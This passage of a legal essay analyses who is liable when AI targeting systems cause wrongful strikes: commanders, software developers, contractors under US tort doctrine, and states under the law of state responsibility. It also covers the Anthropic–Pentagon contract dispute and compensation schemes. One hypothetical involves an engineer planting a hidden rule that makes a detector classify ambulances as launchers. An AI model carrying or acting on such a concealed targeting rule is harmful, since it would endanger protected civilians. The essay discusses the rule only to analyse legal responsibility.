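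Overcash, in *Who's to Blame*, a short legal blog post, takes the idea much further. Because a commander must reasonably understand a weapon before using it, he argues, she is legally responsible for what follows even if the programming was faulty. That goes too far. In the second version of the valley case, the testers never flew the munition over a pipe lorry and the commander saw only a clean result. She could have understood everything in the report and still not known. (Whether the programmers themselves could be prosecuted is a separate question.)

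Breaching a duty to know would not be a war crime under either treaty, any more than failing to verify a target is. The duty would help a prosecutor mostly indirectly. Ignorance helps a commander under Article 30, since one who never asks about error rates can truthfully say that she didn't know them. That defence is much harder to use if her own army requires her to read the test results before each deployment. She then either knew the risk or disobeyed an order, and a military court can punish disobedience without proof of her intentions towards civilians.

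A commander's duty to read test results works only if someone gives her useful results. An army that withholds a drone's failure rate from its commanders makes them harder to convict, so whoever holds the test data should also have a duty to pass it on to them.

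## The liability of developers and their companies

The people who build a targeting system usually see its test data first, so they may know more about its errors than the commander who launches it. Prosecutors still tend to focus on the user. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) begins with a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian. Safety investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, who was allegedly streaming television on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges.

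After a wrongful strike, individual engineers and executives could face criminal charges, and their company could have to pay damages in civil suits. Some companies try to avoid liability by refusing to let armed forces use their software in certain ways.

### Developers as perpetrators

*Mind the Gap* (McFarland and McCormack, 2014) asked whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. In a passage quoted by *Rethinking SLIC*, it observes that a highly autonomous weapon may partly or fully displace soldiers from their traditional roles. If software does the work of a gunner, perhaps its developer can commit the war crimes that a gunner could.

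Timing makes this hard to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the criminal conduct must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but a company might have finished its launcher detector three years before the war. Bo replies that programmers also upgrade software during wars, and that their control over a weapon lasts from the programming until the weapon's effects appear. The point about upgrades clearly holds for a system like Maven. Continuing control is more doubtful for an engineer who left the company before the war and could no longer change the code.

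The prosecutor must also show a causal link between the code and the deaths. If it were enough that the deaths would not have happened without a person's work, far too many people would be responsible, including whoever made the computer chips. Bo would hold programmers responsible only for risks that they could foresee and that their job required them to prevent. A programmer might then be responsible for a badly designed algorithm, but not for a labeller's mistakes or an enemy trick that nobody could have expected.

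In discussing cars, Bo also suggests that designing the user's display is not part of a programmer's job. Somebody at a targeting company has to design it, and the same test should apply to that person. The danger is that a company could divide the work so finely that nobody has to ask whether the whole system is safe.

A commander's decision to launch comes between the code and the deaths. McFarland and McCormack, as Bo reports, think programmers can control a weapon's specific behaviour as well as its general range of behaviour. Their view is most convincing when the commander does not know about a flaw. A commander who knows the error rate and launches anyway has accepted the risk. If the company hid that rate, the commander's decision partly resulted from the concealment, and it would be odd for the company's staff to use that decision as a defence.

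The mental element is the largest obstacle to holding developers criminally liable. Bo argues that negligent programming cannot amount to a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for indiscriminate attacks, but the ICC may not. Bo warns that excluding recklessness would rule out programmers' criminal responsibility in most of the expected cases. Developers can see error reports from every unit that uses their software, so they may be surer than any single commander that it will eventually kill civilians by mistake, but they usually can't say where or when.

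Overcash adds that investigators would struggle to identify the responsible person among programmers, designers and labellers, and that engineers cannot reconstruct why a model made a particular choice. Identifying the person may be easier than it looks, because software companies normally record who changed each line of code and when. That is better evidence than investigators had about who said what aboard the Vincennes. The inability to reconstruct a model's choice is a good defence against the charge that an engineer foresaw a particular error, but it does little to excuse selling a system that the engineer had already seen fail.

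### Aiding and abetting

Bo does not analyze liability for assisting a crime, although assistance describes most developers' work better than perpetration does. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who aids a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that sells targeting software usually does so to make money rather than to facilitate a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it would assist, though its judges disagreed for a time over whether the help also had to be specifically directed at the crime.

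Earlier trials of suppliers depended on what they knew. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales. In 2007 a Dutch appeal court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 17 years in prison for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. His conviction did not require him to have known which village Iraqi aircraft would bomb.

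Not knowing about the specific attack is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds. But targeting software has many lawful uses, and a supplier whose customer strikes mostly lawful targets is more like an ordinary arms manufacturer than like Tesch.

Like command responsibility, aiding requires that someone else committed a crime, so a developer whose detector misleads both the operator and the commander has not aided one. Developers are therefore less likely to be liable for aiding when their system's errors are more convincing. A developer who misleads users on purpose can still be liable, because Article 25 also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent.

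### Common purpose

A developer could also be liable for contributing to a crime by a group that acts with a common purpose. Under Article 25, the contribution must be intentional, and the developer must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The ICC convicted Germain Katanga on the basis of such knowledge in 2014, partly for helping to supply weapons to a militia that he knew intended to attack civilians in the village of Bogoro.

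Liability for contributing to a group's common criminal purpose could apply to an engineer who works alongside officers and hears them decide to bomb a village regardless of who lives there. It is harder to apply to an ordinary supplier, because winning a war is not in itself a criminal purpose. The prosecutor would have to identify a smaller group that intended crimes and show that the developer knew of that intention. A developer who writes code on another continent may never learn that the group exists.

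### Three engineers and one detector

Three hypothetical engineers at the company that makes the launcher detector illustrate how much liability depends on what a developer knows. The first adds a hidden rule that classifies ambulances as launchers. The second discovers that the detector mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers and ships it without a fix or a warning. The third works at a military headquarters during the war and adjusts the model each night after reviewing the day's strikes.

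| Engineer | As perpetrator | Aiding or common purpose | Protection from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds in unlawful targeting | Strong case if he wants ambulances attacked in a war, even if the operators are innocent | Strong if the commanders share his aim | Normally keeps it |
| Ignores a known failure | Very weak at the ICC, possible where recklessness is enough | Weak, because misled users commit no crime | Normally keeps it |
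| Retunes the model during a campaign | Depends on what the reviews showed him | Stronger if he learns that commanders are ordering unlawful strikes | May lose it while he does this work |

The engineer who ignores the failure deserves serious moral blame but would probably escape a war crimes conviction. If the contract required the company to report known defects, prosecutors might find it easier to charge fraud against the government. That charge would punish deceiving the government, but not the harm to the people in the lorry.

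The third engineer cannot argue that his work came before the war or that he knew nothing of the strikes. Suppose a commander who wants more targets tells him to loosen the alert threshold, and he knows from earlier surveys that about 24 more wrong targets will get past reviewers, even if they catch nine in ten false alerts. The commander bears more responsibility because she ordered the change and approves the strikes, but the engineer is no longer remote from them.

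### Engineers who take part in hostilities

A developer's work may also make him a lawful target. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this phrase sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm must result directly from the act, in one causal step, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be meant to support one side against the other.

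Under the guidance, designing and producing weapons is normally indirect participation, while identifying targets for an attacking force is direct. An engineer who writes the detector before the war therefore remains protected. An engineer who fixes a bug for every user during the war probably does too, because the fix improves the army's general capacity, much as work in a munitions factory does. Retuning the model hours before an airstrike to find the launchers that aircraft will hit is much closer to target identification and probably counts as direct participation.

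In the ICRC's view, an engineer whose work amounts to direct participation in hostilities loses protection from attack while preparing and doing that work, and regains it when he stops. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual rejects the idea that someone who takes part repeatedly becomes immune from attack in between. Under its approach, an engineer who retunes a targeting model every night might also be a lawful target during the day, when he is not working on it.

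Taking part in hostilities is not itself a war crime. But a civilian engineer, unlike a soldier, has no immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so an enemy state that captured him could try him under its own criminal law. An enemy that attacked his office would still have to consider the other civilians in the building. Companies should tell their staff about these risks before assigning them to a military headquarters, and armed forces could avoid most of the problem by giving such work to engineers in uniform.

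### Boyle and the government contractor defence

Relatives of the dead may want compensation more than a trial, and a large software company could afford it. In the United States, one obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward.

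The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates the test from that case. A supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. The defence generally does not cover a standard product bought off the shelf, or a feature that the government's specifications did not address. The court's example is an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction.

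If the army orders the looser alert threshold after the company has warned it to expect 294 false alerts, the defence should succeed because the company followed a precise instruction. If the army asks only for a detector that finds 90% of launchers, the defence should fail because the company itself chose the labelling guide that confuses launchers with pipe lorries. A general-purpose language model that the military uses much as other customers do looks like a standard product.

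The condition about warnings gives suppliers a reason to report error rates. But in *Boyle*'s original wording, it covers only dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not, so a company that never tests its detector on lorries carrying pipes has no error rate for them to disclose.

### Koohi and the bar on suits over combat

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not over the combatant activities of its armed forces in time of war. Relatives of some of the people killed aboard Iran Air Flight 655 tested this rule by suing the government for negligently operating the Vincennes, the ship that shot down the plane, and several companies for design defects in the ship's Aegis system. In a separate suit in U.S. District Court, *Nejad v. United States*, relatives of four passengers named 12 contractors, which suggests how many companies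 help equip one ship.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defense system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that courts could hear such claims but upheld the dismissal of those against both the government and the companies. The government was immune because its fighting with Iran counted as a "time of war", even though Congress had not declared war. The companies had no such immunity, but the court reasoned that in wartime encounters nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom authorized military force is directed. It concluded that letting the relatives sue the manufacturers would create a duty that Congress meant to exclude.

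The judges gave three reasons for excluding liability. Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of a lawsuit. Compensating only the victims of negligence would make little sense when war also harms countless innocent people through deliberate violence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while defending their own lives.

The first and third reasons fit sailors with minutes to decide, but not engineers who had years to design a display. Only the point about singling out some victims applies equally to both. The judges also relied on the airliner's failure to communicate its civilian status to the ship, although the plane was transmitting its assigned code. As a precedent for targeting software, *Koohi* protects developers, who have the most time to prevent an error, largely for reasons that apply to people in combat.

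In April 2026, the Supreme Court reduced contractors' protection in *Hencely*, a 6-3 decision. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, had suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor. Army investigators found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, let him check out tools that he used to build the bomb, and left him undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

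A lower court had barred Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did. The Court also quoted with approval a narrower test, under which state law is overridden only if it conflicts with conduct or a decision that can reasonably be considered the military's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling also displaced broader tests used by other appeals courts.

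The majority did not mention *Koohi*, so its status is uncertain. The Navy did not choose any hidden flaw in Aegis, which suggests that a suit over one could now proceed. But Hencely was an American soldier injured after a contractor allegedly broke the Army's instructions, while the Navy had fired on the airliner's passengers. A court could still hold that nobody owed the passengers a duty of care. Foreign civilians, who would bring most claims over targeting errors, may therefore gain the least from the ruling.

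Crootof wrote in April that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, leaving taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians to bear the losses from defects. After *Hencely*, that claim is too broad for injured American troops, but it may still be largely true for foreign civilians. Congress could widen or narrow contractors' protection. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress already protects contractors in atomic weapons tests, and that it could instead limit immunity to contractors who were following specific commands.

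### Other legal systems

The ICC can try only people, but some countries can also prosecute companies. In France, judges have allowed the cement maker Lafarge to be charged with complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria. The Asser Institute's *In or out of control*, which summarizes Bo's research, lists corporate criminal responsibility alongside civil, product and state liability as approaches that may often suit autonomous systems better than prosecuting programmers.

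National criminal law can also require a lower degree of fault than the law on war crimes. Bo explains that in Germany, willingly risking a death is enough for manslaughter, and negligent homicide is a separate offence. She discusses both offences in relation to self-driving cars. A prosecutor who applied them to a wartime strike would first have to address the rule that lawful acts of war are not crimes.

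English courts do not allow negligence claims over decisions made in combat, but they have read that exclusion narrowly. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused by four votes to three to dismiss claims about equipment and training. Soldiers and relatives brought some of these claims after one British tank fired on another in Iraq, allegedly because the ministry had not supplied available identification technology. Although the defendant was the government rather than a supplier, distinguishing choices made in battle from choices made beforehand would suit targeting software much better than *Koohi*'s rule does.

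New European Union rules on defective products will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and do not require victims to prove negligence, so they might help someone injured by a faulty military drone during an exercise in Europe. In a case about a strike outside Europe, a European court might apply another country's law instead.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

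A company can also prohibit certain uses of its software in advance. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

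Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

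The case for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and the law, not a supplier, should decide what armed forces may do. A supplier with its own limits may also be unreliable in a war, when a commander who has planned an operation around its software needs that software to work as expected, however good the supplier's reasons for changing it. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an opinion in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

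Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Crootof writes that the company had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In her view, Anthropic was reporting that its product was unfit for a purpose, not telling the military what to do, and the Pentagon punished it for saying so. Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, beyond the Pentagon's authority and unconstitutional.

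The two sides' strongest points are compatible. The Pentagon does not have to buy software on terms it dislikes, and a company does not have to sell software for uses it considers unsafe. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, there would have been much less to argue about. But it also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, reasoning that the risk is the same whether the software arrives directly or through a supplier. Anthropic sees that as punishment for refusing.

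The courts have split so far, partly because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

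Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no public sign of a decision, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the designation the panel had upheld.

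Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have restricted most of the targeting process. The US was using its products in operations in Iran in March, during the dispute. Shoker and Dorsey argue that company "red lines" set a remarkably low bar, because a focus on fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the decision-support systems the same companies help build.

### Microsoft and Palantir

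In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying it had found evidence that supported parts of a news report published the month before. The Guardian and its Israeli partners had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

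The episode shows how little a cloud provider may know about what its customers do. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, so it began to investigate only after journalists found the story. The unit reportedly moved the recordings within days of the first article. Microsoft's withdrawal still made the work harder and the company's rules more believable, but a customer with a second supplier can often carry on.

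Palantir says that militaries are responsible for targeting decisions. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in the company's 2020 stock-market filing that Silicon Valley engineers know no more than other people about what justice requires. The democratic case for Palantir's view is good, and the view is consistent with Article 57's rules on precautions.

But a military can be responsible for a decision without being responsible for every error in the software behind it. If Maven displays strike options in an order that favours the fastest one, or if a warning disappears when data passes between two programs, that results from the developers' choices. Palantir may be right to deny responsibility for the data about Minab, but that denial would not cover such faults.

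### Objections to company liability

Making companies liable for defects in their products would give them a financial reason to find errors before their customers do. Suppose a court sets damages at $1 million for each death, and the armed forces use a supplier's targeting system in 1,000 strikes. A defect that the supplier should have found makes 1% of the strikes go wrong, and each wrongful strike kills three people. The supplier would owe $30 million, so tests that halved the number of deaths would be worth up to $15 million to it.

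The same example shows why suppliers might leave the market. If the armed forces used the system for 13,000 strikes, the number of targets that US forces hit in Iran in 38 days, the bill would be $390 million. That is nearly twice the contract price, although the supplier would have done nothing differently and had no control over how often the system was used. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported within days of *Hencely* that contractors were likely to reconsider their prices and approach to risk.

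Supplier liability might raise the price of these weapons, but that is not a strong objection, because the buyer would be paying for harm that victims now bear. It would be worse if liability drove away careful suppliers, especially if their systems would have reduced civilian deaths. Governments could prevent much of that loss by capping a supplier's liability and covering the rest. US law already lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work.

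Another worry is that commanders would use a company's liability to shift blame away from themselves. The financial burden could also shift in American courts, because the government keeps its immunity. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, pointed out that under South Carolina law Fluor could have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the military's negligence contributed to the harm.

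Fluor planned to argue that the military was responsible, and to support that argument it might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. Alito saw this as an intrusion on the government's power to wage war. Some secrecy is justified, and the government can ask a court to protect state secrets. But a company facing a large bill has a strong reason to find out what a commander knew. After a strike like Minab, the public might learn more from a lawsuit than from an investigation that the Pentagon can keep closed.

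A more serious fear is that liability would give private firms control over military policy. Alito quoted retired officers who warned that contractors would have to weigh battlefield needs against what a jury might decide years later. A company that had to pay for every unlawful use of its software would want to monitor its customers and veto risky operations, which is roughly what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

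Companies that make autonomous weapons and AI for targeting should be liable for what they control, such as defects, misleading test results and untested updates, but not for a commander's choice of targets. Shoker and Dorsey would similarly require states to show that they use these tools lawfully, and companies to give states the information they need to show this. If liability were divided this way, a supplier that told the army its munition mistakenly attacks one in 50 lorries carrying pipes would owe nothing for a commander's decision to launch it over busy roads. The supplier would have to pay compensation if it had tested the munition only over empty fields and advertised that it made no mistaken attacks.

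## State responsibility and compensation for victims

If the supplier owes nothing for a commander's choice of target, the victims' families can still bring a claim against the state she serves, without having to identify a guilty individual. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in articles that are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. Article 2 requires a claimant to show *attribution*, meaning that the conduct counts as the state's own, and *breach*, meaning that it violated one of the state's international obligations.

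### Attribution

A strike is easy to attribute to a state when its armed forces carry it out. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, counts as the state's own. Under Article 7, this holds even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. If Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in 20 seconds against written procedure, as some of them told journalists, Israel could not disown the strikes by pointing to the procedure.

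When a state's armed forces use an autonomous weapon, the law still attributes their acts to the state. The weapon is not a member of the armed forces, but officers bought it, set its target profile and launched it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries that once jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability. That is a serious problem for a prosecutor who must prove intent, but it matters less in a claim against a state, because a court can judge the decision to launch a weapon that might lose its link.

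The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) adds that international law treats the state as a single legal person, even where national law makes each ministry a separate one. This removes much of the problem of many hands. After Minab, the intelligence agency could blame the commanders and the commanders could blame the database, but the agency and the commanders were both acting for the United States.

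A company's conduct counts as the state's only in certain circumstances. Article 5 covers a company that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, which might include a contractor whose staff ran a strike cell. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. This includes an engineer who loosens an alert threshold because a commander tells him to. It probably does not include an engineer who wrote a labelling guide three years before the war, even if the army was the company's largest customer. In a 1986 case about the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States armed and financed, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to attribute everything the contras did to it because their general dependence on that support was not enough.

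Victims' families lose less than one might expect when AI adds new actors to targeting decisions. If an army buys a system for detecting launchers without asking whether anyone tested it on lorries carrying pipes, and then uses it over farmland, those are the army's own failures.

### Breach

Breach is harder to establish. According to the International Law Commission, there is no general requirement that a state acted intentionally or negligently, and the standard depends on the rule in question. But the rules most relevant to mistaken strikes are duties of care. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target, and still makes an honest and reasonable mistake, has usually not breached them.

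Some lawyers think that directing an attack at a civilian building violates the duty of distinction whatever the attacker believed. The United States and Britain, among others, hold that commanders must be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

In two European cases, the outcome depended partly on evidence of how forces had assessed the target. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. About 100 people died, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. Germany's highest civil court rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, partly because it thought the colonel had used the means available to him to check for civilians and could not have recognized that they were there. In 2022 a district court in The Hague found the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmhouse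 in the Afghan district of Chora in 2007. The Dutch government had not produced enough information to show why its forces considered the farmhouse a military target.

Relying on outdated data is not in itself a breach. In the case of the office building, the brigade staff had left nine days before the strike. If cloud and air defences had prevented any new look at the building, and intercepted calls still indicated a headquarters there, the attacker may have done all that was feasible, in which case the families would have no claim for breach. They have a good claim if a drone could have flown over that morning and nobody asked for one.

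Minab is much closer to the second version, because the attackers chose the date of the strike and had ample opportunity to check the target again. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Iran would have to rely on customary law, which also requires feasible precautions. The analyst's note from 2019 would also help Iran. The United States could reply that the people who approved the target never saw the note, but a state that keeps relevant information in a system its targeting staff can't see has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution.

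**An unforeseeable software fault**, by contrast, probably does not put the army in breach of any duty of care if it tested the munition properly and limited its use sensibly. In the third version of the valley case, a munition kills a driver and his two sons because a one-in-a-million combination of wet pipes, low sun and radio interference triggers such a fault. The army would be in breach if it learned the cause and kept launching the same munition over roads.

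A court taking the stricter view of distinction might find a breach even the first time. The state could then plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. But Article 23 rules out the excuse if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. The family could argue that an army assumes the risk of rare faults when it launches a weapon that nobody can call back. The army could answer that, by this reasoning, it assumes the risk of every hidden crack in an artillery shell. The family has the better argument, because the excuse requires impossibility and the army could have chosen not to launch.

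The burden of proof may decide such a case. The claimant state normally has to prove the breach, while a state that relies on an excuse has to prove the excuse. Since the attacker holds the logs, test reports and target file, a claimant may be unable to show that the attacker failed to make a feasible check. The ICJ faced a similar difficulty in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. Because Albania controlled the area, the judges let Britain rely more freely on inference, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A court could reason the same way about a military that refuses to release its records, though no court has yet done so in a case about targeting software.

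### When allies supply the parts

Suppose one state supplies the coordinates of a building, a second supplies the software that ranks it as a target, and a third supplies the missile. A fourth state's air force fires the missile without checking the building, which is a school. The fourth state is responsible for its own failure to check. The other three may be responsible under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility if they aided the wrongful act "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if they committed it themselves.

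The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* applies this rule to European states that assist US drone strikes. It notes that, besides the two requirements in the text, the Commission's commentary requires the aiding state to give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. If the aiding state must want the unlawful result, hardly any ally will be responsible, because allies usually help for other reasons. But the only mental state that the text of Article 16 mentions is knowledge, and a court could fairly infer intent when a state knows what its help will be used for.

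The knowledge requirement is especially hard to meet when a strike is a mistake. If the air force doesn't know that the building is a school, its suppliers probably don't know either. But the wrongful act here is the failure to check, so a supplier could be responsible if it knew that the air force was striking targets without checking them.

| What the ally supplied | Weak case against it | Stronger case against it |
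|---|---|---|
| Data | It believed the record was current and expected the air force to check it | It knew that the air force struck its coordinates without checking them |
| Software | It disclosed the error rates and had no sign that anyone ignored them | It saw the software propose civilian buildings, knew that officers approved them unread, and kept the service running |
| Missile | It delivered the missiles before the campaign | It sent more after well-documented strikes of the same kind |

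An ally can also breach its own obligations, in which case Article 16 is unnecessary. Officers who develop a target together with the attacking air force may be among "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and their state then has to answer for its own failure to verify the target. If a state instead lends its staff completely to another, their conduct counts under Article 6 as that of the borrowing state, provided they exercise the borrowing state's authority.

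In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, setting off explosions that killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch had relied on American intelligence, and an independent commission concluded in 2025 that they had depended too heavily on their partners' information. An air force that cannot inspect an ally's data can at least ask how old the data is and what the ally did to check for civilians.

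When several states are responsible for the same act, Article 47 lets a claimant pursue any of them, but the claimant cannot recover more in total than the damage suffered. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that only aided the act is responsible to the extent that its help contributed to the act.

Claims against an assisting state are hard to bring. The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of another state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. It might therefore refuse to hear a claim that a European government had aided an unlawful American strike. National courts are also cautious. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis about the American base at Ramstein, which relays data for drone strikes. The judges accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only where there is a serious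 risk of systematic violations of international law, and they found no such risk.

### Claims and payments today

A state that commits a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, guarantee that it won't happen again. It must also make full reparation. After a fatal strike, this means compensation and satisfaction, the legal term for remedies such as an acknowledgement or apology. A guarantee of non-repetition could resemble the journalist Brian Hudson's proposal in Foreign Policy In Focus, under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger an independent review and a temporary suspension of the targeting system in comparable missions.

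States usually owe these duties to each other. Iran could claim for the deaths in Minab, but the families have no general right to bring the claim themselves or to receive the money. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, contrasts this with human rights and investment law, which let the injured party claim and receive compensation directly. A foreign investor whose factory is damaged can therefore be better placed to get compensation than a parent whose child is killed.

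Iran would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the 1955 friendship treaty that Iran used in earlier cases ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew from it. Iran's state-run Press TV reports in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that the government has submitted evidence to courts in those countries. Any civil claims against the United States in Europe will probably fail, because the ICJ held in 2012 that states are immune from suits in foreign courts over what their armed forces do in an armed conflict, even if the conduct was a grave violation of the law of war. Iran's chances are little better in American courts, where an exception for combat protected the US government in the Vincennes case.

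Iran's own courts have been more willing to hear claims against the United States. Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) describes a first civil hearing in Tehran in November, at which survivors and bereaved families from Minab spoke. A judiciary official quoted in Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026) says Iranian judgments against the United States total more than $290 billion and that Iran has enforced some of them. However, few countries are likely to enforce a judgment issued despite American immunity.

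Special commissions have done more for individual victims. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, and Iraq finished paying in 2022. Because the Security Council had made Iraq liable for all direct losses from its unlawful invasion, a family didn't have to show that a particular bomb broke the rules of targeting. Governments are setting up a commission for Ukraine, which might hear claims over the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) objects that one-off institutions like these help "specific and politically popular populations" and have limited jurisdiction. The United States could veto a similar Security Council resolution for Minab.

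States can make voluntary payments to victims without admitting legal liability. The 2010 book chapter *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* calls the American system of such payments the most extensive, but the amounts have varied enormously.

| Incident | Who paid | Payment for people killed or hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | United States | $300,000 for each Iranian victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not |
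| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | United States | $4.5 million for three deaths and the injured |
| Fuel tankers near Kunduz, 2009 | Germany | $5,000 for each victim |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | United States | $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury |

At the rate paid for the Kunduz hospital, the families of the 157 people Airwars has named as killed at Minab would receive $942,000 in total, less than the price of one Tomahawk. At the rates paid for Flight 655, they would receive about $28.7 million, or 30 times as much, assuming that the 34 victims who were not young children all earned wages. Payments were higher where the victims' state could apply pressure, and nothing about the deaths explains the difference. Iran had a case pending at the ICJ when it settled over the airliner, and China was a major power whose embassy the United States had bombed, whereas the families in Kunduz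 had little means of applying pressure. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) calls national payment systems, including the American one, "inconsistent, incomplete, and arbitrary".

### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof wants to replace this patchwork with a duty to pay. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, began with autonomous weapons. She pointed out that one might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so that nobody would be guilty of a war crime. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, an article with the same main title, extended the idea to all weapons. An international body of rules would make states pay for civilian harm that they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.)

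Widening the proposal was sensible. If victims received compensation only for harm caused by autonomous weapons, the driver's family in the valley would receive money after a software error but nothing after the same mistake by a pilot. Armies would also have a reason to avoid autonomous weapons even where those weapons were safer for civilians.

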